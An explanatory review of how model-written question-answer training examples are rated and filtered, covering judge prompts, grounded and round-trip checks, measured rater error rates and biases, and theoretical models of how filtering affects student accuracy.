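# Quality filtering of model-generated training examples and its effect on downstream accuracy

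## How generated question-answer pairs are rated and filtered

After its initial training, a language model acquires many of its skills through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce given answers to given questions. People used to write most of these question-answer pairs, but language models now write many of them because a model can turn a collection of documents into tens of thousands of pairs with little human labor. A model-written pair is called a synthetic example. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student.

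Some synthetic examples are wrong, vague or repetitive, so developers usually add a quality filter. A rater, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, scores each example, and the filter discards those below a chosen threshold. The aim is to raise downstream accuracy, meaning the student model's score on test tasks after training.

The direct way to learn whether examples help is to train a student model on them and test it. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this extrinsic evaluation and note that it is a poor way to select individual examples because it requires a full training run to produce any signal. Rating the examples takes less computation. Ratings measure properties of the text, such as correctness, on the assumption that a student learns more from examples with those properties. That assumption can fail,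 and the textbook warns that a dataset may pass its correctness checks and still not help the student, or even harm it.

### From a statute to a trained student

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that generates question-answer pairs from sections of German statutes. A generator receives the statutory text with instructions to write questions at several levels of difficulty and to support every answer from the text alone. Section 857 of the German Civil Code, for example, states only that possession passes to the heir. A level 1 question asks what happens to a dead person's possession. At level 2, a client who does not mention the statute asks whether the sole heir must wait for court proceedings to get access to a brother's belongings. Level 3 describes a case in which an acquaintance removes valuables from a dead tenant's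 apartment before the heir can get there. Level 4 questions need two or more sections of law.

GPT-4 rates the pairs in a separate prompt, which contains the clause and up to five pairs written from it. The instructions call for a strict, literal reading without outside knowledge. GPT-4 should mark a pair "yes" if the clause answers the question and fully supports the answer, and "no" if the answer adds information, the question is vague, or the pair nearly repeats another one. Some cases still require judgment. For example, the level 2 answer says that the heir does not need to wait for the court. This arguably follows from the clause but is not stated in it, so a literal reader could reject the pair and a more relaxed one could accept it.

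Because the verdict is yes or no, this pipeline needs no numerical threshold. It kept 23,905 of 31,777 pairs (75%). Bashir and colleagues then fine-tuned two student models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), and tested them on questions from sections of law that had supplied no training pairs. On 1,845 multiple-choice questions about the Civil Code, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 75.1%.

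That gain comes from the pipeline as a whole, and these results don't isolate the contribution of the reviewing step. The team never trained a student on all 31,777 pairs. Its simpler comparison set, 15,734 unfiltered pairs, came from a different generation prompt, so it differs from the filtered set in more than the filtering.

### What each rater receives

A rater can only catch faults that its input reveals, and the common raters have quite different inputs.

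| Rater | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | Question and answer, sometimes the source text | Points on a scale |
| Reward model | Question and answer | One number |
| Grounded check | Question, answer and source text | Degree of support, or yes/no |
| Round-trip check | Question and source text, without the answer | A fresh answer to compare with the original |
| Generator likelihood | The generator's own word probabilities | One number |
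| Correctness filter | Final answer and a known answer, or code and its tests | Pass or fail |

A judge is a language model that rates examples according to written instructions. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching models the contents of technical manuals, includes a typical prompt, adapted from Meta's *Synthetic Data Kit*, a toolkit that creates, rates and saves training pairs. The prompt instructs the judge to give up to three points for factual accuracy, two for relevance, two for clarity and three for usefulness in training a model, and to briefly explain each score. The judge receives the question and the answer but no source.

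*DKL* used this prompt to clean its test questions, and the rejected pairs show what such a judge can find. In one, the question asks for the state of a storage volume and the answer is that the state is "present". Another answer lists memory and processor use as not specified. A third refers the reader to a section of a file that is not included in the pair. These faults are all visible in the pair itself, but the judge can detect a fluent answer that names the wrong command only if it has learned the right one. The relevance criterion is also odd, since it awards points for relevance to content that the judge never receives.

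Other judges do receive the source. The judge in NVIDIA's *Frontier Judge QA Filter* (2026) receives images of the document pages and gives five scores from 0 to 5, using a description of what each score means. The script weights these at 0.35 for a correct answer, 0.30 for the strength of the training signal, 0.15 for question quality, and 0.10 each for reliance on visual content and correct format. It divides the weighted sum by 5 to get a score between 0 and 1, and the user sets the threshold.

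When points are added up, a pair with an incorrect answer can pass the filter because its question and format score well. For example, a pair with an incorrect answer (1 point), a weak training signal (2 points) and full marks for everything else scores (0.35 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 5) / 5 = 0.54, which is above a threshold of 0.5. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) describes a pipeline that avoids this by first applying three yes/no tests, one of them for correctness, and discarding any pair that fails one. Two judges then score the remaining pairs on a 12-point scale, where a zero on any criterion also disqualifies a pair. Simpler scales are common too. The judge in *FineInstructions* (2026) gives from 1 point for an irrelevant answer to 5 for one that addresses the question without vague or repetitive content.

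A reward model also scores a question and its answer, but it does not need a rubric. Developers train it on pairs of answers labeled to show which one is preferred, and its score estimates how much people would like an answer. Answers that people like are often correct, but an answer can be pleasant to read and still be wrong.

A grounded check compares each answer with the text it was generated from. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. The library stores the exact source passage with every pair, since a checker that had to search for evidence later could retrieve a similar text with different facts. A judge model receives the passage and returns a score between 0 and 1, with lists of supported and unsupported claims. The developers also recommend using different models as generator and judge, because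 models tend to rate their own output leniently.

Whether the rater has the source changes which pairs it rejects. A companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), applied two methods to the same pairs: a grounded check, which uses the source, and a rubric judge, which does not. For one generator, 8.5% of the pairs were rejected only by the grounded check, 36.6% only by the rubric judge, and 17.8% by both. Across all generators and judges, 23% to 32% of the pairs rejected by at least one method were rejected by both. Whether a pair counts as low quality therefore depends on how it is rated, and rater error alone does not explain the disagreement.

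*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) introduced the round-trip check, which filters pairs without rating them on a scale. A model receives the source passage and the generated question and produces its own answer. The filter keeps the pair only if this answer is the same as the generated one. A mismatch may mean that the generated answer is wrong, but the filter can also discard a correct pair because the question is hard and the model got it wrong.

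Later work tried to limit this loss of valid questions. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) proposes writing two questions for each answer and checking each separately, so an answer is lost only if both questions fail. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) puts each question to six answering models and, in its best setting, keeps the pair if at least five of them agree with the original answer. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 writes the pair and then answers the question again. Agreement is weaker evidence in this case because a model that misreads a passage may well misread it the same way again.

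The cheapest rating comes from the generator itself. As it writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word), and Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, use these probabilities as a score:

score = Σ log p(*aᵢ* | *c*, *q*), summed over the tokens *aᵢ* of the answer.

For each passage, Shakeri and colleagues sample several question-answer pairs, rank them by the sum of the log probabilities the generator assigned to the answer's tokens, and keep the top ones. No second model is involved. They leave out the question's tokens because questions are usually longer than answers and would dominate the sum. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the score also favors short answers. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.33, while one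 of five tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores −0.53. They also tried averaging, but the sum worked slightly better, and they suspect this is because averages favor longer pairs of lower quality. The score measures only how probable the answer was under the generator, so a wrong answer ranks high if the generator gave it a high probability.

Mathematics and programming allow a firmer test, the correctness filter, which keeps a solution only if its final answer matches a known one or its code passes a set of tests. Similar checks exist for models that use tools. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, a verifier examines a generated exchange about the weekend weather in Leiden. It checks that the request to the forecast tool is well formed and matches the user's question, and that the final answer agrees with the forecast. A filter that compares only final answers doesn't check the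 steps before them, so it passes a solution in which two errors cancel out.

### Ten thousand pairs through a filter

Every rater keeps some bad pairs (false acceptances) and discards some good ones (false rejections). Suppose a generator writes 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are bad, and a filter removes 70% of the bad pairs and 20% of the good ones. The filter discards 1,400 bad pairs and 1,600 good ones, leaving 7,000 pairs, of which 600 are bad. The share of bad pairs falls from 20% to 8.6%.

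The filter has more than halved the error rate, but 1,600 of the 3,000 pairs it rejected were good. A share that high is plausible. When researchers checked two filtering stages for *RARE* (2026), a test set for document search, they judged 42% and 49% of the rejected items to be sound.

In general, if *b* is the share of bad pairs before filtering, *d* the share of bad pairs that the filter removes and *w* the share of good pairs that it removes, then the retention rate is

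R = *b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*),

and the share of bad pairs that remains is *b*(1 − *d*) / R. The starting point matters a great deal. With a better generator that writes only 500 bad pairs in 10,000, the same filter removes 350 bad pairs and 1,900 good ones. It now sacrifices more than five good pairs for each bad one, where before it sacrificed slightly more than one.

Raising the threshold removes more bad pairs but also discards more good ones. If a stricter setting removed 90% of the 2,000 bad pairs and half of the 8,000 good ones, the student would get 4,200 pairs, of which 4.8% are bad. Whether that is better than 7,000 pairs with 8.6% bad depends on how much a bad pair hurts and how much an extra good pair helps, neither of which can be calculated from these numbers.

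### Telling quality apart from size, difficulty and variety

The example treats all good pairs as interchangeable, but a filter also changes the mix of pairs. The reviewer in the German law pipeline kept 83% of the pairs at level 1, 74% at level 2, 63% at level 3 and all 441 at level 4. By count, rejections were concentrated in the two lower levels, as Bashir and colleagues write, but level 3, which contains realistic cases, lost the largest share of its pairs. The filtered set therefore has a higher proportion of simple questions about the wording of a clause than the unfiltered set.

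Filtering can also make the set harder, as with a filter built on NVIDIA's rubric, which gives low marks to questions that a reader could answer by looking up a single fact. Filtering affects variety too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise it by rejecting near-copies of pairs already in the set. A likelihood filter probably lowers it, since Shakeri and colleagues got repetitive pairs when they had their generator search for its most probable outputs.

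A difference in accuracy between two students may therefore come from the quality, size, difficulty or variety of their training sets. Researchers separate these causes with three comparisons, and the figures from the 10,000-pair example show what each one holds constant.

| Training set | Pairs | Bad pairs | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered set | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Filtered set | 7,000 | 600 | 8.6% |
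| Random sample, as large as the filtered set | 7,000 | about 1,400 | 20% |
| Lowest-rated pairs | 3,000 | 1,400 | 47% |
| Random sample, as large as the lowest-rated set | 3,000 | about 600 | 20% |

Comparing a student trained on the filtered pairs with one trained on the full set tells a developer who already has 10,000 pairs whether to apply the filter. In *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), a dataset on Indian intellectual property law, a student trained on all 5,721 generated pairs scored 0.67 F1 points lower than one trained on the 4,689 that passed the filter. F1 measures the overlap between the student's answer and the correct one. In this case, the better mix of pairs outweighed the loss of examples. If the filtered set had produced the lower score, either the rater may have chosen badly or the student may have needed more data. The two students also differ in how long they train. If both go through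 their data three times in batches of 32, a student with 10,000 pairs gets about 940 updates and one with 7,000 gets about 660.

Comparing filtered pairs with a random sample of the same size removes the effect of size. If the rater keeps 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, one student trains on those and another on 7,000 chosen at random. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison at many sizes, training students on the top-scoring 10%, 20% and so on, and on random subsets of the same sizes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come close to equal sizes in their own training runs, with about 3,000 examples in most conditions but 5,000 for students whose pairs were filtered only by the grounded check. If the student trained on filtered pairs does better than the one trained on random pairs, the rater selects useful examples, but a student trained on all 10,000 might do better than both. The improvement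 also can't be credited to correctness alone, since the rater may have picked easier or more varied questions. A random sample with the same number of pairs at each level of difficulty would be a fairer baseline.

Comparing a student trained on the lowest-rated pairs with one trained on a random sample of the same size tests the bottom of the ranking. In the example, 47% of the discarded pairs are bad, against 20% in a random sample of 3,000. This 27-percentage-point gap is more than twice the gap between the filtered set and its own random baseline, so any harm from bad pairs should be easier to detect. If the student trained on the lowest-rated pairs does equally well, either the rating misses what matters for the test or the student tolerates bad pairs, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. If it does worse, the rating tracks something that affects accuracy, but the result still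 does not justify the filter. Bad pairs might do damage when they make up half of the training data and almost none when they make up a fifth, which is their share if the developer keeps everything.

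## How accurately automatic raters find bad examples

The filter in the 10,000-pair example lets through 30% of the bad pairs (its false acceptance rate) and discards 20% of the good ones (its false rejection rate). Researchers can measure these rates for a real rater without a student model, by comparing its ratings with human labels on a sample of examples or with known errors they have planted.

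### Judges compared with people

*DKL* audits the judge that filtered its test data, a set of question-answer pairs about two technical manuals. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each pair from 1 to 10, and the team kept only pairs rated 10. This cut the test set from 425 pairs to 313 for the first manual and from 2,269 to 1,554 for the second. Domain experts also examined 50 pairs from each manual and marked 24 of the 100 as ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. The judge removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%), a false acceptance rate of 29%. With so few ill-formed pairs, the data are consistent with a removal rate anywhere from 51% to 85%.

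*DKL* gives no false rejection rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The filter discarded 26% of one set and 32% of the other. At similar rates, it would discard about 29 pairs from the experts' sample. If 17 of those were ill-formed, the other 12 came from the 76 well-formed pairs, which gives a false rejection rate of about 16%.

Factual errors seem to be harder to find than the faults the experts were looking for, which are visible in the pair itself. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician checked 60 synthetic medical examples and found factual errors in six. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, each flagged three of the six. The reported agreement statistics imply that Gemini also flagged nine of the 54 examples in which the clinician saw no factual error, and that Gemma flagged seven. Six errors are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a judge that misses half of them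 provides weak protection against false medical statements.

Judges are more accurate when they can compare an answer with a source or a reference answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that fluency is only weakly related to faithfulness to a source, so the quality of the prose is little help in spotting unsupported claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested judges that check claims against sources. By one annotator's labels, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one, and each wrongly flagged five of 55 supported claims. On different claims labeled by a second annotator, who was more tolerant of slight overstatement, GPT-5.2's agreement with the human labels fell from 94% to 82%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that graded legal answers against official ones accepted 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of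 the right ones, some because they were true but not specific enough.

Tests with planted errors can make automatic raters look more accurate. The judge in *SynthTools* (2025) made three mistakes on 200 deliberately mismatched tool requests and responses, but its developers had first refined it on handmade examples until it reliably caught each type of error. Judges can do much worse on criteria that people themselves disagree about. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared a judge's accept-or-reject decisions with human ratings of trustworthiness. When an accepted item was compared with a rejected one, the accepted item had the higher human rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

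Published rates can also depend on how the auditors drew their sample. For *RARE*, researchers checked 120 accepted and 120 rejected items from the first filtering stage, and found that 8 of the accepted items and 69 of the rejected ones were bad. In this sample, the false acceptance rate is 10% (8 of 77 bad items) and the false rejection rate is 31% (51 of 163 good items). But if the filter accepts three quarters of the items it rates, the same findings imply rates of 26% and 13%.

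Even a low false rejection rate matters when most examples are good. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of judges reviewed 12,726 synthetic labels for products, of which 946 were wrong. The panel corrected 786 of them but also replaced roughly 470 correct labels, or 4% of the correct ones, with wrong labels, so accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 95.0%.

### Programs that check answers or run code

A correctness filter for mathematics needs a checking program that first extracts the final answer from a solution and puts it into a standard form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on solutions from a reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. Typical causes were a different unit, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours",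 or an equivalent expression that the rules did not cover. The rejection rate rose with stronger generators, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. Having a language model recheck only the rejected answers raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, isolated the effect of formatting by rewriting 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their value. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the cases. For the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after a correct answer could get it rejected. Models do not produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages do not give the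 rejection rates for real solutions. One checker also accepted wrong answers because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 up, including 10,001 for 10,000.

The number of correct solutions a developer loses also depends on how many there were. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 rejected solutions and found that 38.5% were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. This percentage can be high even when the checker rejects few correct solutions overall.

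Code tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program passes if no test exposes its fault. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, scored programs with these tests and with about 105 additional tests per task. Inspection confirmed as wrong 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Many of the others failed because of problems in the additional tests, so a larger test suite is also an imperfect reference.

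In a synthetic dataset, a model may also write the tests and the known answer. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a pipeline that verifies both its solutions and its tests, but people who checked 150 of the resulting tasks found that 12.7% had a wrong reference solution and the same share had wrong expected outputs in their tests. Nearly all of the faulty outputs were empty, and the developers added a rule to remove them.

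The table compares raters for which both error rates are available or can be worked out.

| Rater and material | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, ill-formed test questions (*DKL*) | 29% | about 16% (estimate) |
| Two judges, medical facts (*MeditronFO*) | 50% and 50% | 17% and 13% |
| Judge with official answers, law (*Beyond Case Law*) | 3% | 15% |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 0% | 10.4% |
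| Language-model checker, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM (Gupta and Joshi) | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The first two mathematics rows use the same set of problems, so they show a real difference between the checkers. The other rows differ in material and in what counts as a bad example. Rule-based checkers mostly reject too much and language models mostly accept too much, but the reward model is an exception.

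### Why judges misrate examples

Some judges give nearly everything a high score, and a filter cannot separate good examples from bad ones when both get the same score. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The scores from two Qwen models clustered near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS models spread across the scale.

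Judges also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judges with human graders on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below. A threshold of 700 would keep quite different essays depending on the judge. On average, the judges overrated the weakest fifth of the essays by 62 points and underrated the strongest fifth by 216, which narrows the score gap that a threshold relies on to separate weak essays from strong ones.

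A judge may rate the same example differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Averages over a dataset are much steadier. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini rated 200 examples per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide. But a filter decides on one example at a time, and a stable average doesn't show that individual ratings are reliable.

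Taking the majority of repeated ratings removes some of this noise, but it also reinforces a judge's usual verdict when that verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge passes a good pair 70% of the time. A single rating rejects the pair with probability 30%, while a majority of three independent ratings rejects it with probability 21.6%. If the judge passes a bad pair 70% of the time, the same procedure raises that pair's chance of acceptance to 78.4%.

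Length also influences automatic raters. Four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the difference averaged only 13 or 14 words. The longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate length from quality by adding text that was mostly filler to existing answers. Three judges tended to prefer the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. Reward models also differ in how they respond to length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution to a mathematics problem 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A model based on Llama did so 56.2% and 81.2% of the time, respectively, which suggests a preference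 for short solutions.

Judges can also be lenient towards models from their own family. Higher scores alone do not prove leniency because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns, the family's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and still found that Claude and GPT judges, but not Llama and Mistral judges, gave higher scores to models from their own families. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own family with how often other judges preferred that family, and found differences of +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama and −2.8% for Qwen. Effects of this size would change the verdict mainly for pairs near the threshold.

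A more serious problem is that the generator and the rater can make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If models agree this often on open questions too, a round-trip check will pass many wrong answers whenever the second model also fails, even if it is a different model. Better generators may also make errors that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Variation in Verification* (2025), a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

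Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

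Agreement between models is weak evidence that a filter works. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) checked its training-data judge against a second model, and the two agreed on 91 of 100 examples. This shows that the choice between these two judges matters little, but both could be accepting the same bad examples.

### Estimating a judge's errors without human labels

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, propose a way to estimate and correct rating errors from the ratings themselves. They describe a judge by a score transition matrix *T*, where *Tᵢⱼ* is the probability that an example whose true score is *i* receives the score *j*. A perfect judge has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With only two scores, bad and good, the off-diagonal entries are the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

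Since nobody knows the true scores, the method relies on similar examples. It converts each example into a vector that represents its meaning and finds its two nearest neighbors. It assumes that all three have the same true score and that the judge errs independently on each. The error rates then determine how often one, two or all three examples in such a group receive a good rating. Let *p* be the share of bad examples, *a* the probability that a bad example passes and *g* the probability that a good one passes. Then

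*m₁* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*g*,

*m₂* = *pa*² + (1 − *p*)*g*²,

*m₃* = *pa*³ + (1 − *p*)*g*³,

where *m₁* is the share of examples that pass, *m₂* the probability that two neighbors both pass and *m₃* the probability that all three do. The filter in the 10,000-pair example would produce frequencies of 0.70, 0.53 and 0.415. From these,

*a* + *g* = (*m₃* − *m₁m₂*) / (*m₂* − *m₁*²) = 0.044 / 0.04 = 1.1,

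*ag* = 1.1 × 0.70 − 0.53 = 0.24.

The two pass rates must be 0.3 and 0.8, and the first equation then gives *p* = 0.2. This recovers the 30% false acceptance rate, the 20% false rejection rate and the 20% share of bad pairs without any human labels. The equations do not determine which pass rate belongs to the good pairs, so one has to assume that the judge passes good pairs more often.

Pang and colleagues use six scores and solve the larger system numerically. On a pool of 300,000 examples, they estimated that most of GPT-4o mini's errors were between adjacent scores, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B made more errors, which were also more scattered.

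To correct the scores, the method first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how many examples with a given score have the wrong one:

share wrong among examples rated *i* = 1 − *Tᵢᵢpᵢ* / P(rated *i*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of examples whose true score is *i*. For the pairs rated good in the example, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.7, or 8.6%. The matrix does not identify the individual errors, so the method ranks the examples by how well their scores agree with their neighbors' scores. It then gives the least consistent ones the score that their neighbors favor. A further step limits the number of changes, because otherwise many high scores would drift towards the most common score.

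The assumption about neighbors is doubtful for correctness, because two almost identical arithmetic questions can have one right and one wrong answer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to matter less for their ratings, which cover rarity, complexity and informativeness. They also argue that averaging over many groups reduces the effect of exceptions. After correction, the share of Llama-rated examples whose scores were on average within one point of their neighbors' scores rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. The method changes scores to match the neighbors, so this rise is not independent evidence of accuracy.

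Independence is just as important. Suppose a judge misunderstands whole topics, so that three neighbors always get the same rating. In the example, all three frequencies become 0.70, and the formulas give pass rates of 0 and 1, so a judge with many errors would appear perfect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out the same weakness in methods that estimate errors from agreement between models. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) conclude in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the verdicts of a checker used in reinforcement learning are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers it accepts. A developer who wants to know how many wrong answers are accepted needs some labels from outside the system.

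### What a stricter threshold can remove

Raising the score threshold discards the training pairs that score between the old threshold and the new one. This lowers the share of bad pairs in the remaining set only if bad pairs are more common among the discarded pairs than among those kept. That is likely for faults that lower a pair's score by a few points, such as a vague question or missing context. Raising the threshold also helps with bad pairs that occasionally score high by chance, since one that usually gets a 6 will reach 9 less often than 7.

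A stricter score threshold cannot remove a bad pair that already has the top score. *DKL*'s judge accepted only pairs rated 10 out of 10, and seven ill-formed pairs still passed. A stricter threshold also cannot remove an error that the judge shares with the generator and rates highly. Correctness filters have no score threshold to raise, but better tests can catch more wrong programs, and a smaller tolerance would stop a checker from accepting 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

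The extra rejections are also uneven. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A stricter threshold would probably remove mostly hard questions with such a judge, and it would leave longer answers with a judge that favors length. Judges also differ in severity, so each needs its own numerical threshold. Keeping a fixed percentage of the top-ranked pairs avoids that problem, and in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, rankings from the GPT-OSS judges changed little when the prompt changed. But a fixed percentage discards the same number of pairs however many are bad, and no threshold on individual scores can detect a fault in the set as a whole, such as a missing topic.

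## What mathematical models predict about filtering

A rater's error rates determine how many bad pairs reach the student, but not how much harm those pairs do. Theorists study the harm by replacing the language model with a student simple enough to analyze exactly, such as one that sorts points into two classes. Their theorems hold for these simple students, so what they predict for language models still needs testing.

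### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) study when filtering can prevent model collapse, a drop in performance caused by training on generated data. In their main example, a question is a point in space and its answer is one of two equally common classes. The points of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and the two clouds are centered on opposite sides of the origin. A generator labels the points and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A rater then keeps each correctly labeled example with probability φ and each wrongly labeled one with probability ψ, independently of the others. The student, a linear classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, trains on the examples that remain.

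With unlimited data, the student's accuracy is 100% if *p* is below the breakdown point

*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and 0% if *p* is above it. Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, so a student at 0% has learned the two classes the wrong way round.

Counting the surviving labels explains the formula. Out of *N* examples, the rater keeps about *N*(1 − *p*)φ correct ones and *Np*ψ wrong ones. Correct labels pull the boundary one way and wrong labels pull it the other way, so with unlimited data the larger group wins. The student therefore succeeds if

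*p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(φ + ψ) < φ, or *p* < φ/(φ + ψ), where φ/(φ + ψ) is the breakdown point. The proof by Feng and colleagues uses the same condition, that fewer wrong labels than correct ones survive filtering.

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. A perfect filter has ψ = 0, which raises the breakdown point to 100%. The filter in the 10,000-pair example keeps 80% of the good pairs (φ = 0.8) and 30% of the bad ones (ψ = 0.3), so its breakdown point is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. Only 20% of those pairs are bad before filtering, which is below even the unfiltered breakdown point. With unlimited data of that quality, this student would therefore reach full accuracy with or without the filter.

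The theory also covers a rater that is a linear classifier and keeps an example if its label matches the generator's, much like a round-trip check. φ and ψ then depend on how far the generator and the rater each are from the truth and from each other, so the rater's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well it filters.

Two experiments with neural networks tested whether the breakdown point predicts which filters work. In one, a transformer learned to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from 200,000 correct examples. This model, the generator, gave answers within 1% of the truth for about 20% of new matrices. New student models then trained on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a filter, even the student trained on 10 million answers did worse than the generator. Filters with higher breakdown points produced better students, and a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy.

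The breakdown point ranked the filters well, but its exact value did not transfer to the eigenvalue task. Students outperformed the generator once *p*\* passed about 65%, which Feng and colleagues regard as close to the generator's error rate, though their own accuracy figure implies an error rate of about 80%. One likely reason for the gap is that a two-class problem allows only one wrong label per example, while wrong eigenvalues vary and so do not reinforce each other.

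On the same task, the generator's own likelihood worked poorly as a rating. When the generator proposed 50 answers per matrix, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases, but the most probable one was correct in only 19.2%.

In the second experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote summaries of news articles, and three automatic raters were each used to select the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% for training. One rater measured word overlap with a human-written summary. Students trained on its top 12.5% did better than a student trained on the whole set of human summaries, although the test used the same overlap measure, which gave this rater an advantage. The other two raters scored each summary by the probability that Llama 2 or Llama 3 assigned to it. Selection with Llama 2's scores produced a student better than the generator. Selection with Llama 3's scores did about as well as random selection, even though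 Llama 3 is a better summarizer. The measured breakdown points were consistent with this ranking. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 gave higher scores to summaries that were easy to learn from, and that Llama 3's scores correlated less with Llama 2's output.

### What a set with errors is worth

A theorem that assumes unlimited data leaves out the main drawback of filtering, the loss of good examples. Accounting for that loss requires knowing how many clean examples a noisy set is equivalent to. According to the theory of randomly flipped labels, *n* examples with error rate *e* in a two-class problem are equivalent to about *n*(1 − 2*e*)² clean ones.

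Diochnos (2026), in the survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the reasoning, which goes back to work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. Suppose that a classifier's true error rate is *R*. It disagrees with a training label either because the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or because the label is wrong and the classifier is right. The total rate of disagreement is

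(1 − *e*)*R* + *e*(1 − *R*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of them, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still has the lower rate, so choosing the one that best fits the data remains a sound method. But the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6. Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In the full result, a sufficient number of examples is

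*m* = 2 ln(2*H*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*e*)²),

where *H* is the number of candidate classifiers, ε the error rate that the learner must stay below and δ the permitted chance of failure.

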